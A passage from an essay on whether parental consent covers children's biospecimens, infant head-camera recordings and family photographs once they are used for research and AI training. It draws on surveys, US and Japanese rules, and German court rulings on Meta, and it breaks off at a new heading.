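Evans reports in *Does Use of Biospecimens From Children Require Reconsent When They Are Adults?* that Berkman and his colleagues say researchers usually don't need to seek consent again when a child grows up. They argue that Owen's mother can give permission that lasts into his adulthood, just as parents make other lasting decisions for their children, such as those about money or donating umbilical cord stem cells. They would require Owen's consent only if researchers wanted to deal with him directly or if a new study carried more than minimal risk. Berkman adds that biobanks must make it very clear to parents that their permission will still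 bind their children as adults.

The comparison with cord blood fits the tube in the freezer fairly well, because Owen's mother gave it away once. It fits his health record less well, because the record keeps growing and by the time he is 25 may contain things he has never told her. The Boston rule, as Bourgeois and colleagues describe it, draws the line between the two in roughly the right place, since the hospital needs Owen's consent to read what his doctors write after he turns eighteen. But even the old sample can yield new information as genetic methods improve.

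Parents should also have a good understanding of what the biobank does before they give permission that is supposed to last for decades. Prince and colleagues report that parents are often poorly informed. Some falsely believe that the research will treat their own child, and some don't realise that scientists can get DNA from a sample.

US regulators take a stricter line than Berkman does, at least on paper, since OHRP's guidance calls for the new adult's own consent to research on identifiable samples unless an ethics board waives it. Under the regulation on waivers, 45 CFR 46.116, the researchers must show five things:

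1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. They could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information or samples, they could not practicably do the research with non-identifiable ones.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterwards.

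Much depends on the meaning of "practicably", on which Kasperbauer and Halverson say there is little guidance. A hospital that still sees Owen every year for his heart could hand him a consent form. A biobank with ten thousand samples and no current addresses has a much stronger case for a waiver. The fourth condition is also a problem, because if Owen has a right to decide about his blood now that he is an adult, a waiver plainly affects that right. Boards that grant waivers must assume that he has no such right or that the loss is too small to count.

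A biobank can also avoid the requirement by removing everything that links the sample to Owen, since the work then no longer counts as research on a human subject. This gives him some privacy, although Giesbertz and colleagues doubt that anyone can make biological material completely anonymous. But he can't withdraw later, because nobody will know which sample is his. Cannovo and colleagues report that Italy's National Committee for Bioethics opposes irreversible anonymisation of children's samples. The committee wants parents to keep control of the sample and be able to have it destroyed.

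Kasperbauer and Halverson summarise a 2015 proposal by US officials that would have required biobanks to get consent from every donor who reached adulthood, even if they had removed the names, and to destroy the samples of anyone who did not consent. Many biobanks had samples more than a decade old and had lost touch with the donors. Officials dropped the proposal from the final rule, which took effect in 2019, largely because they feared that contacting so many people would hold back medical research.

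Japan has no waiver like the American one. According to Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida (2025), in *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*, the national guidelines require informed consent from the age of sixteen and make no exemption for minimal-risk research. But if the research stays within the broad consent the parents gave, the guidelines don't explicitly require a biobank to ask donors for consent again when they grow up. Instead, researchers usually publish a notice about the study and let people opt out. Few people would read such notices, and for a grown donor who doesn't, this has much the same effect as an American waiver.

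Terui-Kohbata and colleagues also surveyed 41 Japanese biobanks, of which 21 replied. Fifteen of the 21 thought it necessary to obtain consent when a child reached the age of majority. However, only three of the twelve biobanks that held children's samples had ever done so, all in writing and face to face.

### What donors say they want

Aaron Goldenberg and colleagues ran the largest survey on this question. They telephoned 1,186 patients of five American medical centres and asked them to imagine that their parents had let researchers store a sample of their blood when they were babies. Relias Media's *When child donors grow up, is further consent needed?* gives the counts. 543 people (46%) thought that researchers should have to get their permission now that they were adults, and 522 of them said that they might give it. Of those 522, 228 (44%) said that researchers could use the sample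 anyway if they couldn't reach the donor. Across the whole survey, 310 people (26%) found it unacceptable to use the samples without the grown donor's explicit consent.

Kasperbauer and Halverson describe the other 54% as "explicitly opposed" to asking again, which overstates the result. The question was whether researchers should have to get permission, and someone can answer no and still be pleased to be asked.

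Teenagers in British Columbia gave similar answers. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* reports that 55% of 211 adolescents, and 67% of their parents, thought it important or very important for the biobank to seek consent at majority. If the biobank could not get that consent, 54% of the adolescents and 47% of the parents would still let it use the samples. Hartsock and colleagues, citing the same survey, put the importance of asking lower, at 50% and 64%, and say that more than half of both groups accepted continued use. The original paper, *Opinions of Adolescents and Parents About Pediatric Biobanking* (2016), surveyed four separate groups, so the two later papers may be counting different ones. In both papers, at least half of the teenagers thought it important for the biobank to ask, and about half would let it keep using their samples if it could not get consent.

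Murad and colleagues interviewed Americans aged fifteen to seventeen. Most wanted biobanks to seek consent from child donors once they became adults, but only half thought a biobank should discard the sample if it couldn't find the donor. They considered asking especially important for people who had assented between the ages of eight and twelve, who might have understood less, disagreed with their parents or forgotten about it.

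In a study of people with rare diseases from sixteen countries, a majority also favoured asking. Participants said that a biobank that did not ask would be breaking the agreement they thought they had made when they assented. Kasperbauer and Halverson describe the participants as adolescents, but the study's title refers only to "rare disease patients", so the findings may be weaker evidence about teenagers than they appear.

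Of the five studies, only the Australian one involved adults whose own childhood samples were in storage. Rush and colleagues interviewed thirty people aged 18 to 34 who had been treated for cancer as children. Eighteen thought the biobank should ask for permission again in adulthood. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues report that 70% hadn't known the tissue was stored. Even so, Hartsock and colleagues note that all thirty gave permission for the biobank to keep it.

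People can insist on being asked and still accept that research will go on if nobody can ask them. Goldenberg told Relias Media that the survey answers were about control and that people did not want to stop the research. Similarly, a woman who would gladly lend her neighbour a ladder may be annoyed if he takes it without knocking, but she would probably mind less if he had knocked several times while she was abroad.

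None of these surveys could include people the researchers failed to reach, who matter most in deciding what to do when someone doesn't reply. Those who have lost touch with the hospital may trust it less. The thirty Australians had also survived cancer, which might make them unusually grateful to medical research. The figures are therefore weaker support for carrying on without a reply than for trying to get one.

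### If Owen never replies

Kyle Brothers, a paediatrician at the University of Louisville, and his colleagues think there should be a presumption in favour of asking donors for consent once they are adults, but no strict duty. Brothers told Evans that if the donor is still taking part in the research at eighteen, "there is really no excuse for not getting consent". If a biobank has thousands of old samples and no way to find the donors, he thinks ethics boards should be more willing to grant waivers.

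Giesbertz and colleagues describe four policies a biobank could adopt. Under a thin opt-out, the biobank contacts nobody, and Owen can withdraw if he happens to find out about his sample. Under a thick opt-out, it writes to him, explains what it has and gives him a real chance to object. Under a best-effort opt-in, it asks for his consent but carries on if he doesn't answer. Under a strict opt-in, it destroys the sample unless he says yes.

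Policies on keeping children's samples have varied widely. BioVU, the biobank at Vanderbilt University, had more than 16,000 children's samples by 2012 and decided to keep them indefinitely unless the parent, or the donor once an adult, withdrew. At the other extreme, Brothers found an American ethics board that made researchers destroy children's samples when the donors turned eighteen, without letting them first ask the donors for permission to keep the samples.

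The thin opt-out is the hardest to defend. People can't withdraw from something they have forgotten, like Owen, or never knew about, like Tess. Giesbertz and colleagues would allow a thin opt-out only in exceptional cases, such as when the research is very valuable and contact is not feasible. In *From consent to participatory governance*, an interview study about research with stem-cell lines, some scientists gave a worse reason to avoid contact, which was the risk that donors might withdraw. Giesbertz and colleagues answer this objection well by arguing that people should be contacted because they are free to refuse.

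The case for destroying the samples of people who don't reply is stronger than it is usually thought to be. Owen has never consented as an adult, so if the biobank keeps using his blood without an answer, it may be acting against his wishes. Giesbertz and colleagues concede that only a strict opt-in rules this out. A quarter of the adults in Goldenberg's survey wanted that protection, as did about half of Murad's teenagers. A biobank that must destroy Owen's sample if it can't find him also has a good reason to keep his address up to date. It may not try very hard if it can use the sample anyway.

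But silence is usually poor evidence of refusal. *Young Adults with a History of Residential Youth Care* reports researchers' attempt to follow up 400 people who had earlier agreed to future contact. Ten had died, the researchers had no contact details for 18, and they could not reach another 70 despite repeated attempts. Of the 302 (75.5%) they did reach, 65 refused to take part, 80 never finished the survey and consent form despite reminders, and 157 completed the survey. So 168 living people gave no usable answer, compared with 65 who refused. A biobank would be asking for much less than a survey and an interview, so fewer people might refuse, but its only contact detail may be an address from the donor's infancy.

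A strict opt-in treats all 168 as if they had refused. That would exclude many people who would have been happy to help. People who move often are harder to find, so they would probably be excluded more often than others. Medicines tested on the remaining samples might then suit some groups of patients better than others. Destroying Owen's sample would also be as irreversible as deleting Ruth's films, and he might turn up at thirty wishing his blood could help other people with his condition.

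The biobank could instead stop using the sample but keep it, much as Ruth's lab could lock her films away. Boston Children's Hospital does this, according to Kasperbauer and Halverson. Researchers lose the use of Owen's sample for now, but Owen loses nothing, and he or the biobank can get in touch later. Running a freezer for people who may never reply costs money, but in most cases where a biobank shouldn't continue without Owen's agreement, it would do better to keep his sample unused than to destroy it.

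For ordinary low-risk research on coded samples, however, Giesbertz and colleagues are probably right to prefer the thick opt-out and let the work continue if the donor doesn't reply. The harm to Owen is small, the research may help many people, and around half of those surveyed would accept it even for themselves. The balance changes if many people would object to the new use. Giesbertz and colleagues say a strict opt-in may be more appropriate when research involves commercial interests or creates chimeras, which combine cells from different species. Berkman himself thinks that cloning, or making embryos from donated cells, might go beyond minimal risk because people have moral objections to them.

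This compromise depends on the biobank making a real effort to reach donors. Hartsock and colleagues suggest at least three attempts, using the donor's last known address. If Owen's family moved when he was fifteen, sending three letters to the old house would be no better than sending one. A link to his current health record would help, since his doctors probably know where he lives, but it would also tie his genetic data more closely to the rest of that record. If the biobank still can't find people, Goldenberg suggests talking to the communities they came from, which might also prompt some of them to come forward.

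A biobank can also ask participants in advance what to do with their samples if it can't find them later. One site in eMERGE, an American network that returns genetic results to patients, had adolescents aged thirteen to seventeen tick a box to show whether it should keep or destroy theirs. Owen's tick would have no legal force, and his mother might be watching him make it, but it would be better evidence of what he wants than a letter returned undelivered.

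The eMERGE site gave children under thirteen no choice and discarded their samples if it failed to reach them as adults. Hartsock and colleagues would draw a similar line at twelve. Older children's samples could stay in use after three failed attempts to reach them, while younger children's could stay only if the grown donor agreed. It is reasonable to treat the two groups differently, because only the older children have given any sign of their wishes. But in a collection of newborn blood, the rule would remove every donor the biobank couldn't find. If a donor doesn't answer, the biobank could instead keep the sample without using it, and try again when the donor next sees a doctor.

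## Infants' head-camera recordings used to train models

Psychologists have made recordings much like Ruth's, and AI researchers have trained models on them. In the two largest collections open to outside researchers, children wore head cameras that recorded roughly what they saw while learning to recognise objects and understand words. The parents in both projects knew unusually well what they were agreeing to, so if proxy consent can ever settle what happens to a child's data, it should do so here.

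### Who agreed to the filming

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of three children, two in the United States and one in Australia. Each wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week, from around six months of age to roughly two and a half years. The recordings total about 500 hours. All three mothers were psychologists, so they presumably understood how labs use such recordings.

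The researchers also asked the other people who appeared on camera for consent, and they left out any video showing an identifiable person whose consent they couldn't get. That rule can't have covered the infants, who were too young to consent.

The infants sometimes objected to the headband. When a child persistently refused to wear it, the family set the camera down nearby and filmed with it like an ordinary camera. An infant who pulls off the headband probably dislikes wearing it, but nobody can ask her whether she minds being recorded. A camera set down nearby shows more of the child than one on her forehead, so as an adult she might mind that footage more than the headband footage.

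BabyView is newer and larger. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from 31 families, nearly all in the United States, whose children wore a camera on a safety helmet at home between the ages of about six months and three years. The researchers explained the study to parents one to one and paid them by the minute of video, with bonuses for questionnaires, for a total of $18,370 across all the families. Parents chose when to record, but bath times were off limits. In 24 of the families at least one parent had a graduate degree, and seven were families of researchers who study how children think. The project's page, BabyView's *Dataset*, lists 894 hours in its first 2025 release and 1,428 in its second. The team aims for 4,000 hours and expects to keep filming through the 2026–27 academic year.

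Both collections are on Databrary, a website funded by the US National Institutes of Health for videos of child development. Researchers must apply for access. For SAYCam, they must show that their institution has authorised them and has an ethics board, and that they have completed ethics training. For BabyView, the institution signs an agreement that forbids researchers to identify the families or pass the films on. This is much safer than putting the films on a public website, but the two BabyView prohibitions concern the films and do not settle who may have a model trained on them or how they may use it.

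### What the models learned

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child in the SAYCam dataset. Vong and Lake (2026) describe the method in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. The researchers paired what adults said to the child with frames filmed at the same moment. One neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for the words. Training moved the two lists closer together when the frame and words came from the same pair, and further apart when they didn't. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the word ended up close to pictures of balls.

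The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and having it pick the picture that matched, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model did well on 22 kinds of object and place from the child's own videos, but only modestly well on 64 kinds of object in pictures from elsewhere.

That child's home might have been unusual in a way that made the words easy to learn, so Vong and Lake used software to transcribe all 500 hours of SAYCam and trained separate models on each of the three children's recordings. Each child's recordings were enough for a model to learn to match words with objects. The models could also apply what they had learned to the other children's recordings and to photographs of objects on a white background, though the results varied somewhat from child to child.

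Results from BabyView are less encouraging. For *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained two standard kinds of model on the first release. These scored 53.6% and 50.5% on a test of words and grammar where guessing gives 50%. The same designs reached 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. The researchers attribute the low scores to the loose connection between what people say around an infant and what her camera shows at that moment. Their test is also harder than Vong and Lake's, which used mainly common, concrete nouns, so both results can be right.

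Long and colleagues had already found something similar for vision, estimating that a current model would need more than ten million hours of such video to recognise objects as well as people do. The results for language were better. A small language model trained on about two million words of BabyView transcripts picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 63.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% for one trained on the same number of words from CHILDES, an older archive of conversations with children.

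This matters for what researchers need to ask of parents. Someone who studies how models learn grammar can apparently do as well with transcripts, and then has no need to see the inside of Ruth's house. (Transcripts can be private too, but they don't show her face.)

A project at Indiana University kept infants' recordings out of its models' training data. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, used head-camera images of 14 infants' mealtimes to measure how often the same few cups, spoons and chairs appeared. They then built training sets with the same pattern from computer-drawn objects and photographs of animals' faces. Models trained on these sets were somewhat better at recognising new examples than models trained on a more even mix. The researchers still had to film infants to discover the pattern, and many questions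 can't be studied this way. But a child who objected at eighteen would have no complaint about the models, because her recordings weren't used to train them.

### The case for sharing

Long and colleagues complain that most earlier head-camera projects didn't get consent for broad sharing, so other scientists can't reanalyse many of the major datasets. This is a serious loss. The 2024 word-learning result rested on one child, and Vong and Lake could check it because two other families had also agreed to share their films. Sharing also lets a lab study a new question without putting cameras on another thirty infants. Sullivan and colleagues point out that describing the homes where children learn is a step towards helping those who are learning less well.

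The risk to any one child is probably small as long as the recordings stay with researchers who keep to the agreement. Withholding them all until the children are grown would be too much to ask of a field that depends on checking its results.

The case for collecting ever more footage to train models is weaker. Even 4,000 hours is a tiny fraction of the ten million that Long and colleagues estimate. Lin and colleagues are looking for better algorithms rather than more footage, and have set up a public contest in which entrants may train only on the first BabyView release.

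Ruth objected when her films went from a university to a company. Meta's work on BabyView is a mild version of the same move, because it is published research, two of its authors helped build BabyView, and the project's stated aims include building computational models of cognition. But Lin and colleagues also hope for better AI in wearable devices and robots. Parents who heard the study explained in person may have been happy with that, but their children could reasonably see a difference between helping psychologists and helping a company improve its products.

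### Six months to change your mind

BabyView families have six months after each recording to retract any part of it. The researchers release nothing until that period has ended for every video in the batch, so a retracted video never reaches an outside lab. Most withdrawal rights are less effective because people can usually use them only after copies have spread.

The right belongs to the parents, however, and expires six months after filming. For a child filmed on her first birthday, it ends when she is eighteen months old, and even for a child filmed at three, it ends before she starts school. Six months is long enough for parents to notice that a video caught an argument in the kitchen, but by then they can know very little about what anyone will do with the films in ten years.

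The Indiana parents could also have footage deleted early, when an experimenter visited the home at the end of filming, went through the video with them and removed whatever they chose. The main difference is that Ramirez and colleagues consider it unethical to share the raw video, because it shows the faces of people who never consented and details that could identify families. They plan to give Databrary only videos without identifiable faces, masking faces where necessary.

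Because the Indiana team masks faces in the video it shares, a child in the project will have less to retrieve when she grows up, although the team's stated reason for masking concerns bystanders and families in general. Masking also prevents anyone outside the lab from using the shared video to study how infants learn from faces. SAYCam avoided this problem by getting everyone's agreement, which is easier with three families than with the hundred infants in the wider Indiana project.

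Most parents agree to share their infants' data with other researchers when asked. For *A transdisciplinary process-oriented approach to evaluate infant exposure to indoor dust* (Boor, Adolph and colleagues, 2026), a researcher filmed infants at home for an hour with a handheld camera. In New York, 98% of caregivers let authorised Databrary researchers have the data, as did all caregivers in West Lafayette, Indiana. Fewer would let the team show short excerpts to the public, with 75% agreeing in New York and 24% in Indiana.

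These families had already let a stranger film their home for $100, so they were probably more willing than most. They were also asked about sharing with researchers, and might have answered differently about training AI. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that many parents care a lot about who is watching, much as Ruth did at ten. It also suggests that a project can ask about each audience separately without losing most of its data.

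### What a child could take back at eighteen

A child recorded for the BabyView dataset would turn eighteen around 2040. If she then wanted to withdraw, some things would be much easier to remove than others.

The copy on Databrary is the easiest to deal with, since the project could ask the site to remove or lock it. Other labs may have copies too, but they have promised not to pass them on, so there should be a limited number of places to look. Somebody would also have to identify Ruth's films, which are labelled with a participant number instead of a name. If the project has lost the key matching numbers to names by then, Ruth may have to find the films herself by recognising her childhood kitchen.

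What researchers can do when a child objects depends on how many children's recordings they used to train the model. The 2024 word-learning model was trained on one child's recordings, so if that child objected, the researchers could only abandon it. With recordings from 31 children, they could retrain the model without Ruth's. Long and colleagues needed about three days on eight graphics processors to train one of their vision models, which a university can afford. However, retraining does not remove copies of the old model from other people's computers.

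Removing Ruth's films would also create a problem for the Meta contest, whose scores are comparable because everyone trains on the same films. New entrants would be working with a slightly different collection, so the organisers would have a reason to wish she had not spoken up. They could issue a new version of the collection and rerun the main models on it, preferably having told entrants from the start that this might happen.

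Disclosures in published papers are the hardest to undo. Some papers include photographs of a child wearing the camera or frames from the recordings. Papers can also include information about the children's health, which later papers can repeat. This information helps readers judge how typical the children are, but it also means that anyone can read about a child's health, even though researchers need permission to watch the recordings. Researchers could keep such details in the restricted files instead.

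Sullivan, Long, Ramirez and their colleagues describe no plan to contact the children when they grow up, although the US guidance on consent at majority covers research on identifiable recordings. Reaching these children should be easier than reaching a biobank's thousands of donors, because BabyView's first release has 31 families and the researchers have spoken to all of them. They could ask each family now for an address that is likely to last, and promise to write to the child when the child turns eighteen.

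### Cameras in a preschool

Consent becomes harder when filming moves out of the home, as a plan at the University of Washington shows. Researchers wanted preschool teachers to wear cameras during morning sessions, for up to 150 minutes per visit and up to four visits in a month. They would use the footage to develop AI tools for judging how well teachers interact with children.

Cox (2026), in *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI*, initially reported that the programme was opt-out, meaning that parents had to act to keep their children out of it. 404 Media has since revised the article to attribute that understanding to one parent and add the university's reply that a classroom could take part only if the parents of every child gave permission. Privacy International's *Opt-out study involving bodyworn cameras in classrooms to train AI cancelled* still calls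 the programme opt-out. The university dropped the plan after parents expressed outrage, according to PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped* (2026).

By the university's account, one unreturned form would have kept the whole class out of the study, while by the parent's, the researchers would have filmed anyway. The form was a request for parents' permission to include their child, which supports the university's account. But it began with the statement that the classroom "is participating" in the study, and a busy reader might have thought their child was already included. One parent told the Daily Caller News Foundation that many families at the school were migrants who didn't speak English as a first language, and that nobody had translated the forms. An unreturned form from one of those families would have been very poor evidence that they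 agreed.

The university's rule would have protected children whose parents refused, but it would also have put pressure on those parents, because one refusal would have kept the entire class out of the study and the teacher might well have known who refused. BabyView parents can switch off the camera or retract an afternoon's recording without affecting anyone else. The Washington parents would not have been present during recording. They could have withdrawn a child later, but the researchers warned in the form that they might not be able to remove recordings they had already used to train a model.

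Preschoolers, unlike infants, can say whether they mind a camera. The form assured parents that "Your child will not be asked to do anything new or different", so, as with Tess's leftover blood, the children would have had nothing obvious to refuse. A researcher could still have shown them the camera, explained that it takes pictures of the class, and taken it away if a child was unhappy about it.

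## Family photographs in image training sets

Suppose that in 2006 a father posts forty holiday pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing website, so that relatives abroad can see them. His three-year-old daughter, Maya, appears in most of them. He chooses a licence that lets other people reuse the pictures if they credit him and don't make money from them. Nine years later, researchers copy one of the pictures into a collection of faces for testing face-recognition software.

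BabyView's researchers explained their study to each family before filming. When Maya's father uploaded the pictures, nobody had thought of the face collection, so nobody could have explained it to him. He clearly agreed to let people look at the pictures, but it is much less clear that he agreed to anything else on Maya's behalf.

### From Flickr albums to MegaFace

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released links to about 100 million of its users' photos and videos for research. The photos and videos carried Creative Commons licences, standard terms that photographers use to let others copy their work. A year later, a team at the University of Washington searched this collection for faces and built a dataset called MegaFace.

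In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues explain that a few companies had far more photos of faces than anyone else. Google had trained its software on more than 500 million private photos, while the largest public collection had about 500,000, all of celebrities. The team's program took one photo with a large enough face from each Flickr user, then a second from each, and so on until it had about a million photos of more than 690,000 people.

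The researchers then gave face-recognition programs a photo of a person and had them search for another photo of that person among up to a million strangers. Programs that scored above 95% on an older test, which was about as hard as searching among ten strangers, scored between 35% and 75% when searching among a million. They were less accurate with people under twenty, possibly because too few of their training photos showed young faces.

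In this test Maya would have been one of the strangers, so a good program would have passed over her. The next version also used such pictures for training. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) required all competitors to train their software on the same faces of about 672,000 people. *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021) counted 3,311,471 photos from 48,383 Flickr accounts in this version. The photos contain about 4.75 million faces, since many show more than one person.

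### What the licence covered

Harvey found that 69% of the photos had licences that prohibited commercial use. All of them required some credit to the photographer, which the dataset did not give. The university asked people who downloaded MegaFace to use it only for non-commercial research and education, but many of them worked for companies that sell face recognition. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 New York Times report reprinted by the University of Illinois institute IGPA, quotes an executive at the Chinese company SenseTime as saying that its researchers used the photos only for academic purposes.

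Maya's father did agree to more than display. His licence would have let a stranger put the beach picture in a free guide to the coast. But he gave that permission as the photographer, just as he could have for a picture of a lighthouse, so it was hardly proxy consent for Maya. Even if it had been, "reuse of a holiday photo" poorly describes measuring a child's face to test face-recognition software.

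Copyright disputes over training data do not settle the child's position either. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) reports that the Hamburg Court of Appeal rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, the organisation behind another large image dataset. Even if the photographer had won, the ruling would have protected the photographer's rights, not those of anyone in the picture.

Sometimes the person who uploads a picture isn't the child's parent. One boy was in MegaFace because his uncle had posted pictures of a family reunion, and other children were there because a man had photographed them at a public event. An uncle can license his own photographs, but he normally can't give proxy consent for his nephew.

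### Grown children and the law in Illinois

The Times traced some of the people in MegaFace and told them about it. A nineteen-year-old student, whose mother had uploaded family pictures in 2005 and then largely forgotten the account, said, "I wish they would have asked me first". The student liked AI and wanted it to improve. Many biobank donors similarly told researchers that they would gladly have agreed but wanted to be asked. The boy with the uncle, by then fifteen, could not believe that nobody had needed his permission and worried about how it might affect his career.

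Others didn't mind. A web developer told the reporter that people who make information public "should expect it to be scraped", or copied automatically. When she asked about the people in his photographs, he laughed and said he hadn't talked to his wife about it. The reporter found only a handful of people, so their answers don't show how common each reaction is. But the developer's answer shows how easily someone can accept a risk for himself and forget that he is also accepting it for others.

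Most Americans in MegaFace could do little about being included, but Illinois residents had a possible claim. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids private organisations to collect a scan of someone's face geometry without their consent. The act does not cover photographs, but face-recognition software measures the face in each one. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the Times that the act should cover those measurements.

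When the Times published its report, an Illinois resident could claim $1,000 per use, or $5,000 if the use was reckless. The newspaper estimated that MegaFace included between 6,000 and 13,000 people from the state. A company that recklessly used all 13,000 faces once would have owed $65 million, and sixteen such companies would have owed more than $1 billion in total.

Such a claim was not certain to succeed. The University of Washington replied that it was a public university and the act applied only to private organisations. It was also unclear what a company would owe if it took photos from Illinois and scanned them in another state. Still, the act fits Maya's situation better than her father's licence does, because it doesn't treat permission to show a photograph as permission to measure the face in it.

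### Copies of MegaFace

Yahoo had given researchers links instead of pictures so that users could withdraw a photo by deleting it or making it private. The Times found a flaw that left some private photos accessible. The safeguard also failed once anyone saved the pictures, as the Washington team did. If Maya's father had closed his album in 2016, his picture would have stayed in MegaFace.

The University of Washington offered the cropped faces of all 672,000 people in MegaFace as a single download. In 2019 a Times reporter asked for access and got it within a minute. Harvey lists Europol, the Turkish police and the head of the face-search company Clearview AI among thousands who requested it. Other researchers used MegaFace to build new datasets, including one for estimating age and another for recognising faces in low-resolution images such as security footage. The university can stop distributing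 its own files, but it can't recall copies already downloaded or the datasets built from them.

MegaFace gave each photo a number that led back to the photographer's Flickr account, which is how the Times found people even though the dataset did not include names. The university could have used the same numbers to contact the photographers before it released anything. Many would have missed the message, and some would not have been the children's parents, but the message would have reached at least a few families while they could still refuse.

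### LAION-5B and its captions

LAION, a German non-profit, released a far larger dataset, LAION-5B, in 2022. Its entries, about 5.85 billion of them, contained no images, as LAION (2023) stresses. Each entry paired a picture's web address with text that accompanied the picture online. LAION's software had taken these pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures from those addresses. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learned from the pictures and their text what kinds of picture go with what words.

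In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in the dataset. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190. For each report, the organisation had checked fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Because it was looking for children, we can't use these figures to estimate what share of the dataset shows them, but it very likely contains many more such photos.

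The text often revealed more than the picture. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool, though nothing else about them seemed to be online. The information with another photo included a newborn's name and the exact location of the hospital. If Maya's father had typed her full name and her nursery's address under his photo, a stranger would have known where to find her, whereas a file name like "beach.jpg" would have revealed little.

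Hye Jung Han, who wrote the report on Brazil, told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law prohibits processing a child's data without a guardian's consent. If a mother's posting of a birthday picture were taken as consent to any later use of it, the law would protect hardly any of the children whose parents post pictures of them.

LAION confirmed that the photos were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, which it called the best protection. This is partly right, because a deleted picture leaves a dead link, and nobody who downloads the dataset afterwards will get it. But deleting a picture doesn't remove copies that people have already made. A child would also have to search billions of entries for a picture she may not know exists and that her school may have posted.

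LAION had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) says Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links. It judged that only some led to private information but removed every match. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms the removal. The 720 in its title refers to children, and many photos show more than one.

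People who still have the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed, though nobody can ensure they do. Models trained on the old version have not changed, and removing a child's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a link.

### What can happen to a child in the training data

If Maya's picture is in a training set, anyone who opens the set may be able to identify her from the caption, even if they never train a model. If a company trains an image generator on the set, her picture is one of billions that each change the model's parameters very slightly. She may object to that, perhaps because she dislikes the company, but normally nobody who uses the model can tell that her picture was used.

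The model may also reproduce the picture. LAION denied that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers typed captions from the training data into Stable Diffusion and got back images almost identical to the originals. Even a near-copy is harmful if the picture shows a child in the bath. The risk for any one family photo is probably low, since a model is less likely to reproduce an image that appeared only once in its training data. It would be higher for a picture that hundreds of websites had copied.

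Human Rights Watch also describes girls whose classmates used AI tools to make fake sexual images of them. At least 85 girls in Brazil reported this, as did about 50 in Melbourne. This is the worst harm in either report, but the classmates altered photos from the girls' social media profiles, which they could have done to a girl whose pictures were never in LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch argues that photos of real children, taken together, make such tools better at depicting children. That is a reason to restrict the tools and keep children's pictures out of training sets, but a much weaker reason to think that removing Maya's picture would protect her.

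### Meta and the posts of European adults

Companies still train on family pictures, although MegaFace and the original LAION-5B are no longer distributed. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union. It had planned to start in June 2024 but postponed after regulators raised concerns. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which finds the eventual court ruling convincing, notes that Meta used the delay to add a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details.

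Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. On 23 May 2025 the court refused, after the brief review usual in urgent cases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that requires the data and is not outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. The court held that Meta met this test, in a judgment the association has published.

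Meta said it would leave minors' accounts out of its training data. But the judges recognised that adults, schools and nurseries also post pictures of children, and that some of these could be included despite Meta's precautions. For example, the data might include a mother's pictures of her fifteen-year-old daughter even though the selfies on the daughter's own account would be excluded.

The court relied heavily on the fact that Meta's users could object or make their posts private, but it admitted that neither option does much for people who appear in someone else's account. If Maya's father still had her beach pictures on a public Facebook page, only he could object, even if Maya was now an adult who had never used Facebook. Nobody could object to pictures on a school's page. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the court thought the training would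 interfere only slightly with these people's rights and was unlikely to cause them any specific disadvantage, whereas Meta's interest was very significant.

The court decided that Meta didn't need consent, so it did not treat the father's post as proxy consent. This is closer to the view that data use should depend on how it affects people's interests. The judges also found that users had no reason to expect AI training on anything they had posted before 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. If a mother couldn't have expected this use of a picture she posted in 2012, she can hardly have agreed to it for her child.

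The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as facts about someone's health or religion, unless the person has clearly made it public herself. The court said that users can give up this protection only for themselves. But it also held that the ban on using sensitive information about other people takes effect only when the person concerned asks for its removal, which a child can't do for a post she has never seen. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges were not entirely sure that a request was required and left open whether to put the question to the EU's highest court in full proceedings.

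In August 2025 a second German court, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), rejected a similar application because the Dutch foundation that filed it had waited too long. The court still thought it obvious that training on adults' posts would involve data about children. Meta had conceded that its model might very rarely output personal data about private individuals, and the judges concluded that the model must contain such data.

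### "The pictures were already public"

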